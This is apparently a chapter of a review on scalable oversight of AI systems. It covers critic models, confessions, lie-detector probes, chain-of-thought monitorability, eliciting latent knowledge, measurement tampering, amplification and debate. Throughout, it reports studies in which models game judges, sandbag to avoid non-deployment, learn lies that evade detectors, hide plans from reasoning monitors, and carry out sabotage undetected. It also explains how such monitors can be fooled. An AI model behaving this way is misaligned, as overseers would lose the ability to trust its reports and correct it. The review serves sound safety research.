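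McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used reinforcement learning to train a critic for computer code, called CriticGPT. The training data came mostly from sabotaged programs:

1. A contractor edited code written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, and described the bug. The contractor was also asked to check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.
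2. The contractor compared several critiques of the edited code, knowing what they should have found.
3. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and the critic trained against it.
4. When in use, the system generated 28 critiques and selected one by its predicted rating and the number of problems it raised.

Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with bugs that ChatGPT had made, and more than 80% of the time on code with added bugs. The comparison is fairly demanding, because the people who wrote the human critiques had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. But McAleese and colleagues think some people could still outperform the models.

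The critic also found problems in answers that a contractor had rated "flawless" for ChatGPT's training. Most of these answers contained no code. Reviewers who saw an answer with the critic's critique lowered its rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second reviewers without critiques. Part of this difference probably comes from selection, because the reviewers with critiques saw only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. The figures therefore don't show that critiques made reviewers four times as good at finding problems.

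The critic often reported bugs that didn't exist, more often than people did. Critics that caught more real bugs also tended to invent more bugs. Contractors who edited the critic's comments invented fewer bugs than the critic did alone and caught about as many real ones. McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on labels from critic-assisted contractors, so we don't know whether that policy would have written better code. They warn that critics could add consistent biases to the labels.

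Both studies mostly tested whether a critic can point out something the overseer could have seen in the answer. CriticGPT had no record of how ChatGPT wrote the code. It also performed much worse when its training data left out the added bugs, apparently because contractors agreed less about which critiques were good when they had no known bug to compare them with. If only the agent has information about a flaw, nobody else could write a description of it to compare critiques with.

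### Rewarding each step

An agent can also give the overseer more information by showing its work. The overseer, or a reward model that imitates the overseer, can then judge each step instead of just the final answer. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two approaches on grade-school mathematics problems. Judging only final answers produced about as many wrong answers as judging each step, and required fewer labels. But getting the reasoning right required labels for individual steps, or a reward model that gave similar judgements. Among solutions with a correct final answer, Uesato and colleagues reduced the share with faulty reasoning from 14.0% in the previous best system to 3.4%.

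In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI applied step labels to the harder MATH competition problems. They collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps and used them to train a reward model, then used the model to choose the best of many solutions to each problem. The chosen solutions were correct for about 78% of a set of test problems, compared with about 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers.

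These results help detect right answers reached by wrong reasoning, which a verifier that checks only the answer would accept. But people have to be able to judge the steps, and labeling so many of them is expensive. Step rewards also can't reveal a fact the agent leaves out. In the oracle puzzle, the cheating agent could write out 300 plausible coin flips, and every step would look fine.

### Training solutions that a weaker checker can follow

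Rewarding only correct answers can make the overseer's job harder. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for the right final answer. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They became slower and less accurate as training went on, especially on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where an overseer is most needed.

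Kirchner and colleagues then trained a model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. Ideally, this would have two properties. Completeness means that the prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution. The prover has two roles, which it switches between according to its prompt. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct and convincing solutions, and in the sneaky role for wrong but convincing ones. Each round of training has two stages:

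1. The verifier starts afresh and learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover also starts afresh and trains in both roles against the new verifier.

The prover's reward depends on how convincing a solution is compared with other solutions to the same problem. Suppose the verifier scores three solutions 3, 1 and −1. The average is 1, so the relative scores are 2, 0 and −2. In the helpful role, the first solution earns 2 if it is correct and −2 if it is wrong. The other two earn −1 whether or not they are correct, because they were not more convincing than average. The sneaky role reverses the two rewards for the first solution.

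Training worked less well with another reward, which gave a fixed penalty whenever a solution's correctness did not match the role. The researchers suspect that the two roles developed different writing styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics.

They also prove that a prover and verifier have both ideal properties exactly when they are at an equilibrium of a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover then responds. The proof assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real language models don't meet this assumption, and training isn't guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

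In the experiment, the verifier became harder to fool in later rounds, and the sneaky solutions went from having several obvious mistakes to having one subtle mistake. The helpful solutions became more accurate and easier for the contractors to judge. By the end, the contractors judged the helpful solutions about as well as they had judged the original model's solutions, and the prover was much more accurate than the original model. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

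Training worked when the verifier's pretraining used between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 as much compute as the prover's. When it used 1/10,000 as much, training was unstable and the prover was weak. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to follow, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes. The researchers could not rule out that these failures came from poor training settings.

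Solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to check, which is encouraging because this was not part of the training. But people were tested only on easy mathematics under a short time limit, and the human test of the sneaky solutions was a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws. The training also needed the correct answer to every problem, both to train the verifier and to reward the prover. An overseer without the answers would have to rely on a verifier trained on other problems, which might not work on the new ones.

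Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid the legibility tax by solving the problem in whatever way works best and then writing a separate explanation for the checker. The explanation can also have its own reward, which could avoid the conflict between being informative and being rated well.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with such a reward. After answering a user, a model receives an instruction to write a report, called a confession, that lists everything the answer should have achieved, whether it did so, and any uncertainties or difficult judgements along the way. A second reward model scores the report for honesty and completeness. This score affects only the report, and the report doesn't change the reward for the answer. In the copied picture example, an agent that copied and admitted it would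 keep the full reward of 1 for the picture and also earn a reward for the admission.

OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As worded, this is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. If the model had broken its instructions in 40% of cases, it would have failed to confess 11% of its violations. Most of the unconfessed violations seemed to come from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake, and even an honest report can't include a violation the model doesn't know about.

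One test used a weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The judge therefore became worse at detecting failures in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

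Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why the same judge might be harder to exploit in a confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns more reward. The model might also have a 50% chance of fooling the judge of its confession, but it has an easier option there: admitting the cheating and showing how it was done. If the judge accepts such an admission more than 50% of the time, honesty earns more. The judge doesn't need to know the truth in advance, because confirming one specific problem is easier than searching an answer for every possible one.

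This argument works less well for subtle cheating. One reader of the post imagined a judge that has a 0.1% chance of noticing some tampering if the model keeps quiet, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding and rejecting an honest explanation. If an accepted report earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, hiding the tampering earns 0.999 on average and confessing earns 0.95. For confessing to earn more, the penalty for discovered concealment would have to be more than 49. *Improbable Oversight* has the same remedy and the same weakness, which is that the model would rarely experience the penalty. One of the researchers replied that they were exploring heavy penalties for omissions and ways to give the judge more computing time than the model.

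Another reader pointed out that a false claim that nothing went wrong can be as hard to check as the answer itself. This seems right for the copied picture, because the judge can easily confirm an admission of copying if the model names the source, but it can't confirm a claim that there was no source. Confession training therefore relies partly on the honesty a model learns in cases the judge can check carrying over to those it can't.

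Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of this training. Confessions changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, it became more likely to state that the behaviour had made it fail an objective, where previously it might have said it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), in which the model had been told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted to giving wrong answers but left out the most important part, that it had done so to stay below the limit.

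An independent reproduction with a model of about 8 billion parameters partly succeeded. Confessions became more honest with training, even as the model continued to exploit its reward. They mostly stayed honest when prompts pressured the model to lie, but an explicit attempt to override its training made it dishonest. The model's honesty depended heavily on whether it could check its own work.

Confessions report bad behaviour but don't prevent it. In the test with the weak judge, the answers continued to get worse. The designer can't fix this by lowering an answer's reward when the model confesses, because that would bring back the incentive to hide the problem. Another reader suggested using confessions as bug reports about the training tasks. If a model admits that false word counts fooled the judge, the designer can replace the judge before the next round of training. Confessing would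 then not reduce the model's reward in that episode, though an agent that planned beyond a single episode might still have a reason to hide a loophole that earns it reward.

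## Should the overseer read the agent's reasoning and internal state?

Critiques and confessions give the overseer only what a model writes for it, but the overseer can also look at how the agent reached its answer. Most current language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. They also produce activations, the numbers that the layers of a network pass to one another. A designer can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a particular fact from these numbers, such as whether a statement is false. CARE and GeoMin used activations in a similar way to decide which majority answers to trust.

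The agent's reasoning and internal state could both help with informed oversight, since an agent that copies a picture may mention the source in its reasoning or represent it in its activations. How long these signals stay informative depends on how the designer uses them.

### Inspecting a model or rewarding it

Suppose a finished model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them false, and a probe flags 95 of the false ones and nothing else. The probe is useful here because only 5 of the 905 unflagged answers are false. Now suppose the designer trains the model further and penalises every flagged answer. Flagged answers become rare, either because the model has become more honest or because it gives more false answers like the five the probe missed. The designer can't use the probe to tell which happened.

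Any reward model can be hacked in this way, but here the designer may also lose the only means of noticing it. Inspection can also make the signal somewhat less reliable, because developers who keep retraining a model until it passes a check are selecting for models that pass. But they might do this only a few times, while reinforcement learning adjusts the model after every batch of answers.

### The diamond and the camera

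*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond by operating a vault too complicated for people to control. A network called the predictor takes images from a camera in the vault and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the plan is carried out. The system searches many plans and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video would also look good if a thief took the diamond and the camera then showed a fake picture of it. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense have inferred that the camera would no longer show the real room.

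One remedy is to add a reporter, a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, but two very different reporters would pass this training. One is a direct translator, which puts what the predictor has computed into human terms, and the other is a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video.

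| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Diamond is there | Diamond is there |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | Diamond is gone | Diamond is gone |
| The thief takes it and covers the camera with an obviously fake photo | Diamond is gone | Diamond is gone |
| The thief takes it and tampers with the camera undetectably | Diamond is gone | Diamond is there |

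People can supply reliable labels only for cases like the first three, where the reporters agree, so the labels don't determine which reporter training will produce. Any mistakes in the labels would favour the human simulator.

A designer could also try to favour the direct translator by rewarding varied answers, since its answers vary more: it sometimes reports a theft when the video looks normal. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* give a counterexample. Suppose a person who sees a normal video thinks there is a 1% chance that the diamond is gone. A reporter could say "gone" in a random 1% of such cases, using the predictor's internal state only as a source of randomness. Its answers would vary without indicating which diamonds were gone.

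These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe a plausible case in which it fails. They therefore want to rule out the possibility of a human simulator, but they make no claim about how often training would produce one, which would take experiments to find out.

### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four datasets for studying the problem. In one, each example is a short program in which a robber and a protector act on a vault that initially contains a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description. Tampering can make all three positive even when the diamond is gone, for instance by leaving a rock of the same hardness and changing how the vault reports the other two properties.

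The measurements are always right in the trusted set of examples but can be wrong in the untrusted set, where the detection method has no access to the true answers. Of the 20,000 untrusted vault programs, 40% are real positives, with the diamond in place and all measurements positive, and 10% are fake positives, with positive measurements but no diamond. A designer who trusted the measurements would be wrong about one in five of the programs that passed.

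The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to get it to separate real positives from fake ones. Their score is the probability that a random real positive ranks above a random fake one, so guessing gives 0.5. The simplest method is to train on the trusted set and hope the model generalises to the rest. Another uses untrusted examples in which the measurements disagree. Disagreement suggests that something like tampering only partly succeeded, so the researchers can train a probe to recognise these cases and then use it to look for the same signs where all the measurements agree.

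Results differed greatly between datasets. On the vault programs, four methods clearly beat the simple methods, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a model trained on the true answers. In a dataset of stories about an AI system that must earn a certain profit and may deceive its auditors, the probe for signs of tampering did best but was far from perfect. Some probes trained on the easy, trusted stories did worse than guessing there. They scored well below 0.5, which means they tended to rank the deceptions above the real successes.

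No method made much progress on the most realistic dataset, in which the measurements are unit tests and the question is whether a program is correct. This result matters for RLVR on code, but the models were poor at predicting the test results, so they may have had little relevant knowledge to extract. Roger and colleagues also wrote the tampering into the data instead of training a model that learned to tamper.

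Learning from disagreement may become harder as agents improve. Suppose an agent tampers with three measurements and succeeds on each independently with probability 0.8. About 48% of its attempts leave the measurements in disagreement. At a probability of 0.99, only about 3% do. The method also needs several good measurements. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the researchers' post announcing the datasets, calls tampering probably the most important and tractable part of eliciting latent knowledge. One reader objected that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks we would want advanced systems to do.

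Later work on a related task had similarly mixed results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested detectors that flag test examples whose internal features differ from those seen in training, so that an overseer can investigate or discard them. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. An earlier *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* from the same organisation, EleutherAI, reported that methods based on how the network computes its output did not consistently beat simpler ones that used only activations. Judging whole batches of examples worked better than judging them one at a time. This could help an overseer discover that an agent is tampering, but not label a single episode.

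### Training with a lie detector

All these detectors examined fixed examples. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested what happens when a detector influences the rewards. Cundy and Gleave made 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the background says that a company's app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer denies that anything has.

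The training has three stages:

1. Expensive, reliable labels on 5% of the examples train a probe to detect lies from a model's activations.
2. Simulated labellers compare the answers to the remaining questions. They prefer a lie to the truth unless the detector flags it, in which case a reliable labeller reviews it.
3. The policy trains on these comparisons.

On the Bradley–Terry scale, an undetected lie is worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share $p$ of lies, a lie picked at random earns on average

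$$2(1-p) - p = 2 - 3p$$

Lying earns more reward than telling the truth only when $p$ is below one-third. If the policy couldn't predict which lies would go undetected, even a fairly poor detector should make honesty the better strategy.

In the experiments, the detector had to be much better than that. With GRPO, a policy trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies lied in 93% of its answers. A random lie would have earned an average reward of only 0.29, but the policy had learned to tell lies that the detector missed. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, only 8% of answers were lies. The share of lies fell abruptly at a detection rate of roughly 70% to 75%.

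Catching more lies also means flagging more truthful answers. The detector caught about 68% of lies when allowed to flag one truthful answer in 1,000, and about 91% when allowed to flag one in 100. With 100,000 truthful answers to label, the second setting would mean about 1,000 unnecessary reviews instead of 100. The extra reviews seem worthwhile if they prevent a policy that lies most of the time.

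The training method mattered too. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to existing pairs of answers, produced lies less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't have the policy try its own answers and learn which ones score well. A strong KL penalty also helped, because it kept the policy close to a starting model that was mostly honest. At a detection rate of about 70%, lies almost disappeared under a strong penalty, while about 90% of answers were undetected lies under a weak one. Developers who have dropped the penalty cannot count on this protection.

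Some of the honesty may have depended on the reward model's limitations. When the detector catches 90% of lies, few undetected lies are rewarded in the data, and the reward model may not learn to favour them. A stronger reward model, trained on the true reward values, generally led to more lying at the same detection rate. More capable models might also need fewer examples to learn which lies escape detection, but detectors were more accurate on larger models. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend in honesty with size, but their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, and a lie always meant contradicting something in the background information.

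They recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, less exploration during training, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest model, and a separate monitor kept out of training. The monitor seems especially important because a designer with only one detector can't easily tell whether the other precautions have worked.

### Probes as rewards

A probe can also supply the reward directly. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model makes up, in Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, checked claims in Gemma's answers, and the researchers trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations. When a probe flagged a claim, the model being trained had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes then scored the retractions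 and corrections, and these scores formed part of the reward.

Probes are attractive because they are much cheaper than using Gemini as the judge. Scoring the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800 in computing, while Gemini would have cost about $344,000. The designer needs Gemini's verdicts only to train the probes, so this is semi-supervised reinforcement learning that uses the model's own activations as the cheap signal.

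The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of that reduction did not come from a more truthful policy. Without the monitoring system, the trained policy hallucinated only 10% less than the original. The untrained model hallucinated about 31% less when the monitor flagged claims and the model placed its own corrections in the text. The policy made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so its 10% reduction did not come from saying less. Gemini also graded the final results, so errors in its verdicts could affect both the training and the test.

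The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model instead of the policy's own, so the policy could fool them only through the text it wrote. Another part of the reward required that text to be clear and relevant. Prasad and colleagues saw no sign that the policy learned to evade the probes, but they trained for only 360 steps and acknowledge that more training could change this. Cundy and Gleave's policies did learn to evade a detector that read the original model's activations, so a frozen copy is not enough on its own to prevent evasion.

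Other experiments have gone worse. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, trained a very small Qwen model on Countdown puzzles. A probe could identify the model's correct solutions almost perfectly, but performance collapsed when they added the probe to the reward. This was a student project, but every answer could be checked exactly. In robotics, *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports that internal features of a robot's policy were related to success, but that choosing actions by these features greatly raised the internal score without making the robot more successful.

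Two unreviewed forum posts disagree on how much probes add when a program can already check the answer. *Mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for RL* reports that adding internal features to the usual reward raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 64% to 83% on grade-school mathematics. In *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a model trained on simple arithmetic mostly found obvious tricks that could be detected without a probe. It almost never produced the subtler tricks that a probe might have caught, so training could not reinforce them.

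### Reading the written reasoning

Written reasoning is easier to use than activations because a person or another model can read it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (December 2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale used then did not appear to reduce monitorability much. A developer could also run a smaller model for longer to match a larger model's capability with more readable reasoning, though this would cost more.

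In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The company was still reassured by this finding, because a model with little control over its reasoning will have difficulty keeping anything out of that reasoning.

By September, the evidence was less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly released model, reports that Astra controls its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

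OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card as also reporting a decline on the standard monitorability tests. The card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on the written reasoning, some of the fall could be because misbehaviour was harder to see.

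Penalising a model for bad reasoning can teach it to conceal a plan instead of giving it up. Cundy and Gleave describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in which the reward included a monitor's verdict on the model's reasoning. The reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor.

For this reason, OpenAI tries to hide the reasoning from the automated graders that score its models in training. OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* disclosed that graders had nonetheless seen the reasoning in a limited part of some released models' training. The company corrected this and found no clear evidence that monitorability had suffered. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a researcher at Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis. Hiding the reasoning removes only the direct training pressure on it. The same network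 writes the reasoning and the answer, so training on the answer can still change how the model reasons.

The design of the network can also make reasoning harder to read. OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before producing any text. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning becomes completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. OpenAI has released datasets and code from its monitorability tests, which other developers could use to test their own models.

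## How can a weak overseer be made strong enough to judge a stronger agent?

An overseer who can read an agent's reasoning still has to understand it. The reward engineering problem assumes an overseer smarter than the agent, so where agents already outperform people, somebody has to build that overseer. Capability amplification builds one from a weaker system by calling that system many times or giving it longer to think. The amplified system is slower and more expensive to run, but that may be acceptable if it supplies only a small share of the labels.

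Iterated amplification uses several copies of the current model to produce answers slightly better than one copy could give, much as a team of engineers can design an aircraft that none of them could design alone. It then trains the model on those answers and repeats the process with the improved model.

### Two rounds of amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this idea into a training method. A person, H, works with copies of a model, X:

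1. H receives a question and splits it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of X answer the smaller questions.
3. H combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. X trains to give that answer directly, without the intermediate steps. This is distillation.
5. The process starts again with the improved X, which can now help with harder questions.

Suppose there are five boxes, each containing the number of another box. Box 1 contains 3, box 3 contains 4, box 4 contains 2, box 2 contains 5 and box 5 contains 1. H has to say which box someone reaches by starting at box 1 and following the numbers for four steps. H has little patience and will only open two boxes or ask the model two questions before answering.

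In the first round, H answers two-step questions without help. H opens box 1 and finds 3, then opens box 3 and finds 4, so the answer for box 1 is 4. The same procedure starting from box 4 gives 5. X trains on these answers until it can answer any two-step question immediately.

In the second round, H gets the four-step question. H asks X where two steps from box 1 lead, and X answers 4. H then asks where two steps from box 4 lead, and X answers 5. H gives 5 as the final answer, and X trains on four-step answers like this one. A third round would cover eight steps and a sixth would cover 64, but H would still ask X only two questions for each one it receives.

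Distillation reduces the work needed to answer a question. If every question had five parts, answering one ten levels deep would otherwise mean answering nearly ten million of the smallest questions. With distillation, each round needs only H and five calls to the latest model.

The method can also use the amplified system as a judge, by learning a reward function from it and training the model to earn a high reward. This is closer to Christiano's plan for reinforcement learning than training the model to copy the amplified system's answers, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls "imitative amplification". The 2018 experiments used only imitation.

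Those experiments covered the box puzzle, with up to 64 boxes, and four other algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a graph. A short program replaced H. To consult the program less often, Christiano and colleagues trained another neural network to imitate how it split questions and combined answers.

The experiments compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model trains on the true answers. Amplification learned all five tasks without being given the true answers to the harder questions. It did so with at worst a modest slowdown, and used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that split the questions.

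The experiments are good evidence that training can remain stable when a model learns from a teacher built out of itself. They don't test whether people can split real tasks, because the researchers chose tasks that a program could split perfectly. The researchers acknowledge this, and also point out that the training questions have to include all the smaller questions that splitting produces, which a designer would have to arrange for a realistic task.

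### Early work with people and books

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied this problem with human participants in the late 2010s. In one set of experiments, programmers each worked on a puzzle for about ten minutes and left notes for the next person, who had not seen the earlier work. In others, participants judged claims about a text in small steps, and nobody saw the whole argument. These experiments were small and did not establish that many short contributions can replace one person thinking for a long time. Ought later turned to building a research assistant from language models.

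In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed a version for rewards, called recursive reward modelling. For example, a user judging a fantasy novel could get help from agents that summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop. Each helper trains with its own reward model on a task that is easier to judge than the novel. If a helper's task is still too hard for a person to judge, other helpers can help the person judge it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the hierarchy of reward models ultimately rests on human judgement, so a mistake at the bottom can affect everything above it.

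In 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried a similar method for summarising whole books. They trained GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then to summarise groups of those summaries, and so on up to the entire book. The people who supplied examples and comparisons could judge each step from a few pages, without reading the book. The best model's summaries matched human-written ones in quality for about 5% of books. Many of the others read more like lists of events than coherent accounts.

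Summarising a book in parts shows one drawback of splitting a task. A minor detail in chapter 2 may explain the ending, but a model that summarises chapter 2 without seeing the rest of the book may leave it out. A person who checks only the higher-level summaries can't see that it is missing.

All this work predates current models, which can summarise a whole book without splitting it up. Checking the summary is still a problem, and research since then has mostly given the overseer a critic, sometimes as part of a debate.

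### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks a winner. The winner gets a reward and the loser gets an equal penalty, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The judge doesn't need to find the flaw in a long argument, because the other debater is trying to point it out.

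*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a program, and a second claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first system traces through the function to defend it. The second disputes one step of the trace, which uses a code library, and the first quotes the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can look up the version in a minute and decide the debate without understanding the rest of the code.

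In principle, debate lets a judge check very long arguments. If one debater presents an argument with a million steps, the other can say which half contains the mistake. They keep halving the chosen part this way and reach a single step after about 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle much harder problems this way than it could alone. But their proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the mistake.

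Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Suppose $x$ is the product of two huge prime numbers, and a dishonest debater claims that $x$ is prime. It divides the numbers between 1 and $x$ into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. The honest debater can use a fast test to learn that $x$ is not prime, so it knows that at least one of these claims is false. To identify a false claim, it would have to find a factor, and much of modern encryption relies on how hard that is. If it guesses, it will probably choose a range with no factor and lose.

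This is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts that neither side can answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite 2020 work by Beth Barnes in which such arguments arose naturally in experiments, so the problem is not limited to prime numbers.

### Putting probabilities on the parts

Prover-estimator debate changes the second debater's task. The prover splits the problem into smaller claims. The second debater, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true, and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover gets the direction right, it earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error; otherwise it earns none. The debate continues with the chosen claim until it reaches one that a person can judge.

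In the example, suppose that exactly one of the ten ranges contains the smaller factor, and that neither debater has any idea which. The estimator gives each claim of "no such factor here" a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks a range at random and says that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 the rest of the time. Its average reward is

$$0.9\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0$$

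Saying "too high" also earns 0 on average. The prover can gain only if it has more knowledge of the individual claims than the estimator does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can keep the prover's advantage small without using much more computing power than the prover, if each step has only a few parts. The computing power the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of parts.

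The method can also reject correct arguments. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on its conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support the drug is stable because it would hold even if several of them were flawed. A proof with 1,000 steps can be unstable because one wrong step can ruin it. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and the mistakes never occur together, the proof is certain to contain one. The estimator can therefore defeat a correct but unstable proof by expressing slight doubt about every step.

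Rejecting some correct arguments is safer than accepting wrong ones, but much of mathematics and engineering depends on long chains of exact steps. An agent trained this way would have to find sturdier arguments or get no reward. The proofs assume that people judge the final claims correctly, and they don't guarantee that training will find the strategies the proofs describe. A July 2026 revision corrected a mistake in the original main theorem, which used a different definition of stability.

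### Do debates help real judges?

In early experiments, debates tended to help the judge when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, possibly because they simply quoted the relevant passages. When the judge could see everything, the benefit was small or absent.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as the risks of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a mistaken view. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Accuracy did not improve when a single adviser argued for one of the answers instead.

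The gain is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and a reward that is wrong so often would be a poor basis for training. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions that participants had not seen debated, but the evidence for this is very weak because the difference was well within what chance could produce.

Debate did not consistently make language models better judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could have been due to chance. When similar models judged in groups and discussed the debate, a judge that disagreed with the rest was more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one.

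*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. In its experiments, a strong model solved programming and logic problems, another copy of that model criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Both debaters could give their own assessment rather than defend an assigned side. Adding the critic clearly helped three of the five model pairs tested and made no difference to the other two.

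Criticism helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two critic-judge pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a designer could measure both conditions before relying on a critic.

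In the successful pairs, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions. Accepting wrong solutions seems to be the more harmful kind of mistake in training. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Much of debate's benefit here may therefore come from having a separate critic.

### Training against a judge with a critic

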